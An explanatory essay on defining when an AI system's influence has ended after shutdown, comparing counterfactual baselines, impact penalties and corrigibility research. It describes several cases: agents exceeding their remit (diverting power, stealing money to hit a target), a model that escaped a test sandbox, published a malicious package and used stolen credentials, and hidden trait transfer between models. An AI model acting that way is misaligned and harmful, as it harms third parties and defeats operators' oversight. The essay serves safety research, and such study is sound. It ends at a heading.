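# Counterfactual standards for when an AI system's influence on the world has ended

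## What is the difference between a halted AI system and one whose influence has ended?

The influence of an AI system is the difference it makes to what happens in the world. Some of that difference can come after someone has switched the system off, so halting a system and ending its influence are separate events. They may happen seconds or years apart, and for some systems it is hard to say what the end of influence would look like. Some AI safety researchers ran into this problem while trying to build systems that let their operators shut them down, and others while trying to build systems that change little beyond what their task requires.

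An AI system can halt while its influence continues. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines that someone tells an AI to paint a car pink. The AI starts by building nanomachines, microscopic devices that copy themselves and will do the painting. Its operators then press a working shutdown button. The AI switches off, or saves itself to disk, and takes no further action, but the nanomachines it has already made may carry on.

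Nothing has gone wrong with the button. The computation has halted, and no new decision will come from the AI. But the machines are still copying themselves and spreading paint, and they are doing so because of what the AI did before anyone reached for the button. (Yudkowsky's remedy is an abortable plan, one that the AI arranges from the start so that it can break off at any moment with little lasting effect.)

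The same thing happens without nanotechnology. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people interrupt dangerous machines, that a halted software agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. In one of his scenarios, an agent that controls a country's energy allocation diverts power to its own computation, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. The plants stay down after the agent is halted. Their capacity returns over days, and the population has no backup supply in the meantime.

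### Influence as a comparison between two worlds

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. An action is anything the agent does that can change the world. For a present-day AI agent, acting usually takes more than the model alone. Perez notes that a model that "sends" an email only emits a request, and the program with access to the email account sends it. The state of the world is its whole condition at one moment. In the toy worlds that researchers use for experiments, the state is the position and condition of every object on a small grid.

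Time in these toy worlds moves in steps, and the agent must choose an action at each step. Researchers therefore include a null action, which stands for doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an action with the same effect as the agent being off for that time step. Doing nothing can still be dangerous, for example if the agent is steering a crane and the null action leaves the crane uncontrolled.

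If a vase lies in pieces on the floor, the pieces alone don't show whether this is the agent's influence. Comparing them with a photograph of the room from before the agent arrived doesn't settle it either, because rooms change by themselves. In one toy world that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry diner. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the diner eats it, and the agent had nothing to do with its disappearance. In another, a vase will smash when it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent's task is to lift it off. When the agent does this, its influence is that the vase is intact, even though the vase looks exactly as it did before.

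Such cases are settled by comparing the present world with a baseline, which is the actual or hypothetical world used to measure an agent's effect. Saying that the agent saved the vase means that the vase is whole in the present world and would be broken in the baseline. Every claim about influence has this form, including the claim that influence has ended. The baseline is usually a world that never happened, so nobody can observe it. A researcher can rerun a simulated episode with the agent idle, but outside a simulation somebody has to estimate what would have happened.

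Influence also includes more than harm. Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to explain side effects, which are disruptions that an agent's task did not call for. An agent that has to cross a room quickly may knock over a vase on the shortest path, although it could have walked around it. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. Only the knocked-over vase is a side effect, but the agent caused both outcomes. The pink paint is also the agent's doing without being a side effect, because the car's owner asked for it. Anyone who wants the world to look as though the agent had never acted must therefore want the paint removed too.

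### Three kinds of effect

When the operators press the button, the agent's past effects are in different conditions.

Some effects that remain after a shutdown are finished and reversible. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a household agent that takes a dictionary off a shelf to read and afterwards puts it back. If the agent is shut down while the dictionary is on the desk, the dictionary will stay there. Nothing more will happen, and although the agent can no longer return the dictionary to the shelf, anyone else can.

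Some effects are finished and irreversible, like a vase that the agent broke while crossing the room. Nothing more will happen, but nobody can restore the vase. People can sweep up, buy another one or compensate the owner, but each of these adds something new without removing what the agent did.

The remaining effects are still unfolding. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a moving belt and is then shut down. Anyone who inspected the room at that moment would find the vase whole, but a couple of time steps later it reaches the end of the belt and breaks. This is a delayed effect, a consequence of an earlier action that occurs after the agent has stopped acting. It is the only kind of effect where a quick response matters much, because people have only a short time to lift the vase off the belt before the damage is irreversible.

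Real cases tend to mix reversible, irreversible and ongoing effects. A garage can strip the car's pink paint, but the materials that went into the paint are gone for good, and the nanomachines are still multiplying. Reversibility also comes in degrees. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and he describes unwinding a completed trade as slow, costly and incomplete. Even after the desalination plants come back, people will still have gone days without water.

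### Three standards for the end of influence

There are three natural ways to say when a system's influence has ended, and they differ in the world that they use for comparison:

- Under the stopping standard, influence has ended once the system takes no new action.
- Under the dated inaction standard, influence has ended once the world matches the one in which the system took no action from a stated earlier date onward.
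- Under the never-existed standard, influence has ended once the world matches the one in which nobody ever switched the system on.

An exact definition must also specify how closely two worlds have to match. This requires a deviation measure, which is a rule that turns the difference between them into a number. The plain versions of the definitions are enough to show how much the answers differ.

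Suppose the car's owner installed the AI in January, ordered the paint job on Monday morning and pressed the button at noon on Wednesday. Under the stopping standard, the AI's influence ended at noon on Wednesday, while the nanomachines were still fully active.

Under the dated inaction standard, with Monday morning as the date, the AI sat idle all week in the comparison world, so there are no nanomachines and the car has its old colour. The AI's influence is therefore not over on Wednesday. It is still not over when the last nanomachine wears out, because the car is still pink. The choice of date determines which of the AI's actions count. If the AI released the machines on Tuesday afternoon and the chosen date is Tuesday night, the machines are present in both worlds. Their work then doesn't count as the AI's influence, which may be over while they are still copying themselves.

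The never-existed standard goes back to January and, unlike the other two, counts what other people did because the AI was there. Perhaps the owner closed an account with a local garage because a machine at home could do the job. That would be a difference between the actual world and the one without the AI, even if the AI had never done the job. Krakovna and colleagues note that researchers have defined inaction in two ways. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, two philosophers who worked on low-impact AI, used a world in which nobody turns the system on, whereas Krakovna and colleagues used one in which the agent is present and always takes the null action.

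### What the choice means for whoever orders the shutdown

A person who orders a shutdown usually wants to know afterwards whether the matter is closed. In the desalination example, suppose an official has cut off the agent's access to the grid. Under the stopping standard, she can record the time and close the case. Under the dated inaction standard, counted from the hour when the agent first diverted power, the case stays open at least until the water is running again, and probably until the country has repaired the damage from the shortage. Under the never-existed standard, she would also have to find out what the grid looked like before the agent came and who used to do its job.

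The EU's AI Act requires that an overseer can bring a high-risk system to "a halt in a safe state", but Perez observes that the Act does not settle what a safe state is. Older industries had to work this out for themselves. Material in a chemical plant may be hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and cutting the power abruptly can cause the release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, to a condition engineers have defined in advance.

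The choice of standard also affects what the system should do when ordered to shut down, because stopping immediately can conflict with undoing its influence. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. If it lets go of its heavy machinery as soon as the signal comes, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has begun to build, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. The operator may therefore have to choose between an immediate halt and less remaining influence. Potham and Harms describe a similar dilemma on a smaller scale, in which an agent is painting a car when its owner tells it to shut down. It starts to put away the brushes and asks whether it should stop at once or put the paint away first to avoid a mess. The owner lets it tidy up, which is an easy decision when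 only paint is involved but would be harder if he had ordered the shutdown because he no longer trusted the agent.

Even the stopping standard, which looks the simplest, requires deciding what "the system" includes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal identity of AI agents, describes a company that shuts down one running copy of its model while the larger legal entity to which the copy belongs continues. According to the paper, that entity has not been shut down. The nanomachines raise a similar doubt. One can describe them as leftovers of the AI's work or as subagents, which are separate systems that an agent builds or starts and that can keep acting after the agent has stopped. If they count as part of the system, the button on Wednesday did not halt it.

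### Where the question arose

The first of the two lines of research concerns corrigibility, an AI system's acceptance of correction by the people who made it. Soares and colleagues introduced the idea because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist being turned off, since it will achieve less of that goal afterwards. They studied a simple model with a shutdown button and asked how to design an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed but doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. They also required that any subagents it builds obey shutdown commands, a condition that *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) repeats a decade later. They assumed that the programmers could already specify what shutting down means, but called this assumption unrealistic and used the half-finished building to show why.

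Much of the later discussion has focused on whether the agent is willing to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states the problem as two conditions. In the relevant circumstances, the agent must shut down when someone requests it, and it must not try to prevent such requests. Yudkowsky's car painter could satisfy both conditions and still leave its nanomachines running.

Research on low-impact AI began with agents that were still running. The aim was to keep them from doing damage, such as breaking a vase, without having to list every object they should leave alone. Designers usually do this with an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward in proportion to its measured deviation from a baseline. Researchers therefore had to specify the baseline, and their work gives the most detailed answers to the question of what to compare the world with when measuring an agent's influence.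 Applying these answers to halted systems takes some care, because the designers wanted to guide an agent's successive actions and didn't need to certify that its influence had ended.

Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, treats harmless shutdown as a special case of low impact. It describes an agent that wants to be off and builds a subagent that consumes all the matter in the universe to make sure nobody ever switches the agent back on. The agent would be halted, but its influence would be about as large as possible. The entry separates two goals that a designer might give an AI for when someone presses the shutdown button. The first amounts to switching itself off and doing nothing else. The second is to abort all earlier plans and actions safely, with little impact, before shutting down. The entry describes the second goal as more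 desirable but harder to build, and recommends working on plain shutdown first.

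## How can the three standards be stated precisely?

The comparison worlds in the stopping standard and the dated inaction standard differ only in when the agent goes idle. Krakovna and colleagues write s_t^(k) for the state of the world at time t if the agent follows its policy until time k and then goes idle, taking only null actions. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and time runs in steps from 0, when the agent starts.

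*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that research on low-impact AI mostly uses two members of this family. With k = 0, the agent never acts, which gives the initial inaction baseline. With k = t − 1, it leaves out only its latest action, which gives the stepwise inaction baseline. Dates in between are also possible. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) considers an agent that picks a plan for a limited window of time and compares it with doing nothing from the start of that window.

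Now suppose that the agent halts at time T, which amounts to taking null actions from then on. The actual world at any later time t is then s_t^(T). The agent's remaining influence relative to date k is

D(k) = d(s_t^(T), s_t^(k))

where d is the deviation measure. The value can change with t, because some effects keep growing after the halt, so anyone who reports it should also give the date of inspection.

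### Why the stopping standard tests conduct

The stopping standard sets k equal to T. This compares the actual world with itself, so under any sensible deviation measure D(T) is zero for every halted agent, whatever it did before, even if it released nanomachines. Dates later than T also give zero, since the agent would already have been idle.

So the stopping standard has to be a test of the system's conduct rather than a measurement of the world. Checking whether a system meets it requires looking at what the system did, for example by searching its logs for actions after T. This is a valid test, but the result would be the same however much damage the system had already done.

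Chance events add a complication. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine an agent that stands still in a room. A person may walk in, and there is a 10% chance that the person knocks over a vase. If the baseline were an average over all the ways the day could have gone, it would contain one tenth of a broken vase. On a day when the person did break it, the motionless agent would be responsible for the other nine tenths.

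They propose comparing the agent's world with a specific alternative in which every chance event turns out the same way. In a simulation, this means reusing the random seed, the number from which the program generates its chance events. D(T) is zero only under this condition, because two runs with different chance events can differ even if the agent does the same thing in both. The condition is harder to meet for dates before T. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could apply it outside a simulation, where nobody can replay a week with the same chance events and an idle agent.

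### Earlier dates, and a world outside the family

Choosing a date k before T gives the dated inaction standard. D(k) then measures the consequences, including delayed effects, of everything the agent did between k and T. With k = 0, this includes all of the agent's actions.

No choice of k gives the never-existed standard, because every world in the family starts from the same state, in which the machine is already there, somebody has paid for it and people know about it. Even with k = 0, the owner may well spend time trying to find out why the machine does nothing. Lindner and colleagues write in a footnote that "the mere presence of the agent can influence the environment".

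The never-existed world therefore needs its own symbol, s_t^∅, and its own rules for how events unfold. In the usual model, each action, including the null action, has a table of probabilities for what happens next. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds a separate table for a world without the agent. How much is missing from such a world depends on the event that defines it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015), for example, keeps the finished machine and only blocks the signal that would turn it on. In the widest version, the machine, its cost and people's knowledge of it are all gone.

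A method that needs less computation is to delete the agent from the record and leave everything else as it was. Tumer and Wolpert (1999), in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, did something like this for routers, the devices that pass traffic through a computer network. To give each router a goal that served the whole network, they took the network's actual score and subtracted the score it would get if everything the router had affected were set to zero. They compared the result to the change there would have been if the router "had never existed", and named the formula after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*.

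Setting everything the AI affected to zero requires only a full record of what happened and a rule for scoring it, which Tumer and Wolpert consider a crucial strength. But they also call the edited record "fictional", because it may describe a sequence of events that could never have happened. If a traveller took a train because an AI recommended it, the edited record shows her making no journey, though she might have driven without the AI. The never-existed standard depends on what she would have done, so it needs a causal model as well as a record.

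### A worked example

Suppose the owner of an AI agent pays a £50 licence fee on day 0. On day 2 the agent sets up a daily payment of £10 from the owner's account, starting on day 3. On day 6 the agent sends a message, and the recipient acts on it. At the end of day 8 the owner orders the agent to stop, and it halts at once. Nobody cancels or changes the daily payment.

By day 20 the owner has spent £230, which covers the licence and 18 payments from the account totalling £180. Let d be the absolute difference in the owner's total spending, and assume that without the agent he would have spent nothing on a replacement.

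In a second run, the agent responds to the order by cancelling the payment and then halts. Only six payments have gone out by then, so the owner has spent £60 plus the £50 licence fee, £110 in total.

| Comparison world | Owner's spending in that world by day 20 | Difference if the payment keeps running | Difference if the agent cancels it | Does that world contain the message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
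| Agent stops at the end of day 8 without cancelling | £230 | £0 | £120 (less spent) | Yes |
| Agent inactive from day 5 | £230 | £0 | £120 (less spent) | No |
| Agent inactive from day 0 | £50 | £180 | £60 | No |
| Agent never existed | £0 | £230 | £110 | No |

In the first run, the money difference measured against inaction from day 5 is zero because the payment was already in place, like the nanomachines released before the chosen date. Inaction from any other date after day 2 also gives zero, while inaction from day 2 or earlier gives £180. The difference also depends on the inspection date. Measured against inaction from day 0, it was £60 when the agent halted and has grown by £10 a day since.

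Cancelling the payment adds £120 to the difference in the first two rows and subtracts £120 from it in the last two. Under the stopping standard, cancelling is new influence because the agent changed the world after the order to stop, but under the day-0 standard it is repair. Both descriptions are correct because they answer different questions, and an agent that has to satisfy both standards will fail one of them.

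The £120 in the first row is consistent with D(T) always being zero, because it appears when the comparison starts from the owner's order. In the second run, the agent halts slightly later, after it has cancelled the payment, and if T is that later moment, D(T) is still zero. A stopping standard therefore has to specify whether the comparison starts from the order or from the halt, and an owner who distrusts the agent will prefer the order.

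Even after the cancellation, the account stays £60 lower unless somebody recovers the money. The never-existed row includes a further £50 for the licence fee, which the agent could not have avoided because the owner would have paid it even if the agent had never done anything. Armstrong and Levinstein face a similar problem with the electricity an AI consumes, which they exclude from their comparison because it depends too directly on whether the AI is on. Excluding the licence fee for the same reason would make the amounts of money in the last two rows the same.

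Anyone who can choose the date k after seeing the table can choose the result, and the agent's supplier would pick day 5 and report that no influence remains. Chen (2026) addresses a similar problem in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a working paper on insuring the individual actions of AI agents. Chen prices each action by comparing its risk with that of a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The contract fixes the default in advance so that an operator can't later pick whichever default makes the difference in risk look smallest. Whoever sets the standard should likewise write down k before the agent starts work.

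### What the money misses

The message doesn't appear in the money columns. Suppose it advised a friend of the owner to turn down a job, and she did. In the first run, the day-5 row gives a difference of £0, but the friend would have the job in that comparison world and doesn't have it in the actual one. The agent's influence since day 5 has therefore not ended under the dated inaction standard, even though a measure based on the owner's spending can't detect what remains.

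Cancelling the payment doesn't help her either, and a second message on day 8 might not help. By then the employer may have hired somebody else, and she may have signed a lease in another city. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on it.

A broader deviation measure would catch more of this. Armstrong and Levinstein would compare millions or even billions of varied facts about the world, so that a powerful AI could hardly do anything large without changing some of them. But even with a longer list, somebody would still have to decide how to weigh the items against each other, such as how many pounds a lost job is worth, or else report them separately. The choice of d is as much a part of the standard as the choice of k, and a claim that influence has ended means little unless it specifies both.

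### Test, goal or constraint

People can use the same standard to judge an agent afterwards, give it a goal, or restrict its plans in advance. These three uses affect the agent very differently.

A test is for the people who evaluate the agent. On day 20 the owner works out that D(0) is £180 and decides whether to ask for the money back. The agent has halted, so the result can't influence its behaviour, and it didn't need to know about the test. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues kept two scores: the reward the agent was trying to earn, and a performance score it could not observe, which measured whether it had done the job safely by the designer's standards.

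Marklund and colleagues also use their no-agent world to test whether an agent does harm. They call an agent's performance detrimental if it falls below the value, by the designer's preferences, of the future in which nobody deploys the agent. Unlike the never-existed standard, this test compares the value of the two worlds and doesn't require the worlds themselves to match. An agent that cured a disease would pass easily, but under the never-existed standard its influence would be enormous and far from over.

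A goal is built into the agent's objective, usually as an impact penalty. Krakovna and colleagues write this penalty as β · d, where d is the deviation and β sets how much it matters. The agent can accept the penalty if its ordinary reward is large enough to outweigh it.

But giving an agent a number to reduce also gives it a reason to find shortcuts. If the agent in the example wanted to reduce D(0) to zero, it would cancel the payment and then look for the missing £60. It could take the money from a stranger's account and pay it to the owner. The owner's spending would then match the comparison world, but the agent would have more influence than before. The measure would be a crude but harmless test of a halted agent, whereas making it a goal also gives the agent a reason to keep working after the order to stop.

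A constraint rules out certain plans before the agent carries them out, whatever the reward. Krakovna and colleagues consider this too rigid for general use. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable could not break an egg, even if someone asked for an omelette. Chen's less strict proposal gives the agent a risk budget, and a gate allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its added risk fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise the gate blocks the action, replaces it with the safe default or refers it to a person. If the gate had applied a similar limit of £100 to spending, it would have stopped the daily payment on day 2, because a forecast to day 20 would have put the cost at £180. The agent could have proposed a payment that ended after ten days instead.

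All of this depends on the forecast. Chen proves that total risk stays within the budget with high probability, assuming the estimates are high enough for all the actions the gate considers. A test needs a different kind of knowledge. Naiff and Goel describe comparing the world with one in which a past event didn't happen as counterfactual reasoning, and doing the same for a future event as causal reasoning. On day 2 the agent has to predict what the payment will do. On day 20 the owner can see the payments on a bank statement, but has to work out what would have happened without them.

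Not every standard suits every use. "Take no action after the order" works well as a constraint, because the agent can follow it without predicting anything and the owner can check the logs. An exact match with the world in which the agent never existed can't work as a constraint on the agent's plans. The owner paid the licence fee before the agent made its first decision, so every plan would break the rule, including the plan to do nothing.

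## Is it enough that the system takes no new actions?

For many systems, taking no new actions is enough. If someone closes a program after it has summarised a document, nothing is left to stop, and the stopping standard gives the right answer with almost no effort. The standard can fail when the system was keeping something stable that goes wrong without it, or when it has left something running.

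### The case for the stopping standard

Any system can meet this standard, whatever it has done before, but almost no system that has acted can strictly meet the dated inaction standard or the never-existed standard. Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, so a small disturbance can grow into a large one, and the world in which an agent has acted will differ fundamentally from the one in which it did nothing. Months after a delivery robot's first outing, the weather may differ from what it would have been without the robot. Before such a system could meet either standard, someone would have to decide that differences like this don't count.

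People can also check from a system's own activity whether it has met the stopping standard. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated whether its models had reached the internet during security tests that were supposed to be sealed off. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing transcripts on 23 July. By the next day they had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 test runs they reviewed, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Working out the consequences took longer. A model's transcripts show what it did, but many of the effects occur on other people's computers. On 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations, and the other two had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

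The stopping standard also gives an agent no reason to meddle with the world, because nothing it does after the order to stop can improve its result. An agent that is trying to match some other world has such a reason, like the agent that takes £60 from a stranger to balance its owner's account. If something needs repairing, people can do it themselves or ask another system. Removing the incentive to meddle is probably the best reason for an operator who no longer trusts the agent to prefer this standard.

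Formal work often assumes part of the same idea. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, use a null action in which the agent does nothing by being off. In a static environment, where only the agent changes anything, they predict that the same state will repeat forever if the agent does nothing, so a halt ends all change. But they don't assume that every environment is static, and they allow for delayed effects, such as the vase that breaks at the end of the belt.

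Research on making agents accept shutdown often focuses less on what happens afterwards. One proposal is to train an agent to have no preference about how long it runs. The agent may prefer one course of events to another if both last equally long, but when they differ in length it chooses between them at random. Given some further conditions, such an agent won't sacrifice anything to make an early shutdown less likely, so in almost all situations it has no reason to resist shutdown. Each course of events is a sequence of states and actions that ends at shutdown, and none of the conditions concerns the state of the world after that, so an agent could meet all of them and still leave behind many scheduled jobs.

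An agent like this can also be reckless. If it cares only about its user's bank balance, it will steal $2 rather than earn $1 honestly, even if the theft makes an early shutdown almost certain. The usual reply is that people can shut the agent down and retrain it. That prevents the next theft but doesn't undo the first, and it would be much less reassuring if the agent had done something that nobody could repair. Copies of the agent would accept shutdown too, but this doesn't help much because somebody would still have to find them. The proposal is about whether people can stop an agent, and it may succeed at that without settling when the agent's influence ends.

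### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction is safe for some systems, such as a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues argue that it can be disastrous when a task requires continuous control. If an agent driving a car on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash.

A driver on a winding road who holds the wheel still will soon crash, so the car is safe only while the driver keeps acting. This also makes inaction a poor baseline for an impact penalty. If the penalty compares each moment of driving with what would happen if the driver did nothing, the baseline always leads to a crash. If the penalty counts only losses relative to that baseline, the driver could scrape a parked van without being penalized, because the crash would have been worse.

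Lindner and colleagues consider this a particular problem for the stepwise inaction baseline, which starts from the previous moment, when the car is already moving. The initial inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent took over from a human driver mid-journey.

Suppose a passenger orders the driving system to stop, and it immediately stops acting, so the car leaves the road. The log shows no action after the order, and D(T) is zero as usual. Yet the system clearly had a part in the car leaving the road, since nobody else was driving. Its inaction was dangerous because people had come to depend on its actions, but the stopping standard ignores everything before the order, including how that dependence arose.

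When a system controls a running process, it isn't obvious what "doing nothing" means. Suppose an AI controls the boiler in a block of flats and someone cuts its connection. The burner may stay at the last setting the AI chose and overheat the building. It may shut off when it loses the signal, and in winter the pipes freeze. Or an ordinary thermostat may take over. In all three cases the AI is off and has taken the null action as Krakovna and colleagues define it, but the outcome depends on how an engineer wired the boiler, perhaps years before the AI was installed.

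Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy they know to be safe and use it as the baseline instead of inaction. But this can take a long time and isn't always feasible. They say that designing safe baselines for continuous control is an open problem, which researchers have to solve before they can use impact penalties for such tasks.

An AI system could be halted through a fixed procedure, like the one operators follow to shut down a chemical plant. The stopping standard would then forbid all new actions except those in the procedure, and people could still check compliance against a log. If they distrust the AI, they can cut it off at once and leave the procedure to a separate, simpler controller, such as a thermostat.

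### What a halted system can leave running

Even when nothing depends on a system, its earlier actions may still be having effects. The simplest case is a scheduled job like the £10 daily payment. Published software is harder to stop, because everyone who has downloaded it has a copy. The system may also have started other agents, and building a subagent can be enough to make an impact penalty ineffective. People may still be acting on the system's messages, and developers may have trained other models on its output.

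One incident that Anthropic disclosed shows how far published software can spread. In a test, a model called Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the hour or so that the package was online, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure.

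The model was still running when this happened, so the incident isn't an example of effects after a halt. But halting the model would not have taken the package off PyPI, where other people's computers could install it without any further action from the model. PyPI's own security systems removed it. The model did not know the security company existed when it published the package, so an operator could not have found out where the package had gone just by reading the model's plans.

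The package could be installed for only an hour, but the damage may have lasted much longer. A stolen password keeps working until its owner changes it, and an owner who hasn't noticed the theft has no reason to change it. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic did not notify the organisations until 27 July.

### When one model's output trains another

Developers often train one model to imitate another's outputs, which is called distillation. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can pass on traits that do not appear in the outputs, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiments on models that anyone can download.

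In the original design, experimenters use an instruction or fine-tuning (additional training of a finished model) to give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal or a tendency towards misaligned behaviour. The teacher then produces unrelated material, such as number sequences, computer code or written-out reasoning. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait, and the experimenters fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. For comparison, they fine-tune a second student on the same kind of material from a model without the trait. They then ask both students questions that don't mention the trait.

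Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the central finding. In one test with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, they instructed the teacher to favour Donald Trump. The student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the comparison student. They also trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a developer who inspected the data this way would have learned almost nothing.

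A student model can in turn become the teacher of another. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had each continue 30,000 number sequences. They kept only answers made up of digits and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy generated the numbers used to train the next, and so on for ten generations. Only the first model in each chain was trained on text about owls.

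When asked to choose an animal, those first models mentioned owls every time. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and to 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned them in 300 attempts. Deleting the first model in each chain as soon as it had written its numbers would not have changed the later results. Under the stopping standard, that model's influence would have ended ten generations earlier.

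How much should this worry a developer who has just retired a model? The effect has some clear limits:

- In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model, meaning the model from which both started, or at least behave alike. Vo and colleagues cite later work in which ordinary prose carried a trait between different kinds of model.
- Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of their three models, Ministral-8B. Chess moves carried traits less strongly than numbers did, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training that should have made them more likely to.
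- Two of Vo and colleagues' three chains started from teachers that they had picked because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. The percentages describe those chains and don't predict what a typical teacher would pass on.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model instead. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that comes before a conversation. One student model, trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them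 in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable channel between models.

Vo and colleagues saw the same dependence on the prompt, but their other results are less reassuring. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted towards that of the owl-loving teachers. When the experimenters added a tenth-generation student's shift to the original model, it began to mention owls even without the system prompt. A student can therefore pass a behavioural test while still carrying the influence of a model that no longer exists.

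Developers may be able to block or detect such traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to one direction in the teacher's internal activity, and removing that direction when generating the training data prevented the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a trait from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student, without access to the training data. It also questions whether students learn the preference itself. Most teachers in these studies favor the thing in question, so a student that keeps naming owls may have picked up only the concept of an owl. Either way, the student behaves differently because of the teacher, which is enough to count as influence.

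So the channel is narrow, and most of the evidence here comes from small models with traits that experimenters planted. The channel would matter most to a developer that uses one version of a model to produce training data for another built on the same base. The developer would see from the old version's logs that it had stopped, and the file of numbers it left behind would look harmless.

### Aftermath and processes still running

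A system's influence should not count as continuing just because someone remembers one of its messages. The memory is part of the aftermath, the lasting results of something that is over. A daily payment the system set up is different, because a bank's computer is still carrying it out. This suggests a stronger version of the stopping standard, in which influence has ended once the system takes no new action and nothing is still carrying out its plan.

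But a standard based on plans permits too much, because some of the effects that most need stopping are accidents. Yudkowsky's nanomachines may keep copying themselves after the car is pink, even though no plan calls for more of them. The owl-loving models passed on their preference without planning to.

A better test might be whether anything is still executing instructions that the system issued. An engineer can often answer this without judging whether the instructions were good. By this test, the daily payment counts as continuing influence, but the friend's decision to turn down a job does not. However, the owner would lose the same amount if the agent had instead emailed the owner's bookkeeper asking her to send £10 every day, and she did. Arguably, the bookkeeper makes her own decision each morning, since she could query or refuse the request. That argument is weaker if she never looks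 at the request again, and weaker still if the bookkeeper is another AI agent that makes any payment requested by email. There is no sharp point at which a recipient's choice becomes the mere execution of an instruction.

The test also misses the vase on the conveyor belt, because the belt isn't following any instruction from the agent. One could widen the test to cover any change that is still under way and that somebody could interrupt. That would include the vase, the payment, the nanomachines and the bookkeeper, but also a school's heating schedule and a hospital's appointment reminders, if an AI had set them up. Nobody wants these to stop just because the AI has stopped. Someone has to choose which processes to end, and knowing that they are still running isn't enough to make that choice.

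The choice could perhaps depend on which effects are normal for the task, but people may want even a normal effect stopped. Almost any way of painting a car pink leads the neighbours to notice, while very few ways lead to machines that multiply without limit. The neighbours' noticing could then count as aftermath and the machines as unfinished business, without judging whether either is good or bad. But suppose that most ways of closing a damaged nuclear plant would release some radioactivity. The release would then count as aftermath because it is normal for the task, even though the people living nearby would still want someone to stop it.

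Lindner and colleagues similarly argue that designers who use deviation measures still need to specify some notion of value, because the size of a change doesn't show whether it is harmful. An agent that moves around may change the weather. In a chaotic atmosphere, the same kind of disturbance could lead to a slightly different afternoon or a hurricane, but people care only about the hurricane.

The line between aftermath and running processes is therefore only rough without such a judgement, and it doesn't separate harmless effects from harmful ones. A scheduled birthday greeting is a running process that can safely continue. Bad medical advice may remain only in a patient's memory by the time the system halts, but the patient may still act on it.

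The rough line is still useful for making an inventory. At the time of the halt, an operator can list the jobs the system scheduled, the agents it started, the software it published, the people it wrote to and the datasets that contain its output. The operator needs records and some rules for borderline cases, but doesn't have to judge which entries are bad. People can then decide whether to stop each entry, leave it alone or put somebody in charge of it. The daily payment would be easy to deal with, but a file of numbers that another team has already used for training would be much harder, because deleting the file would not change the trained model.

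## How would one specify a world in which the system never existed?

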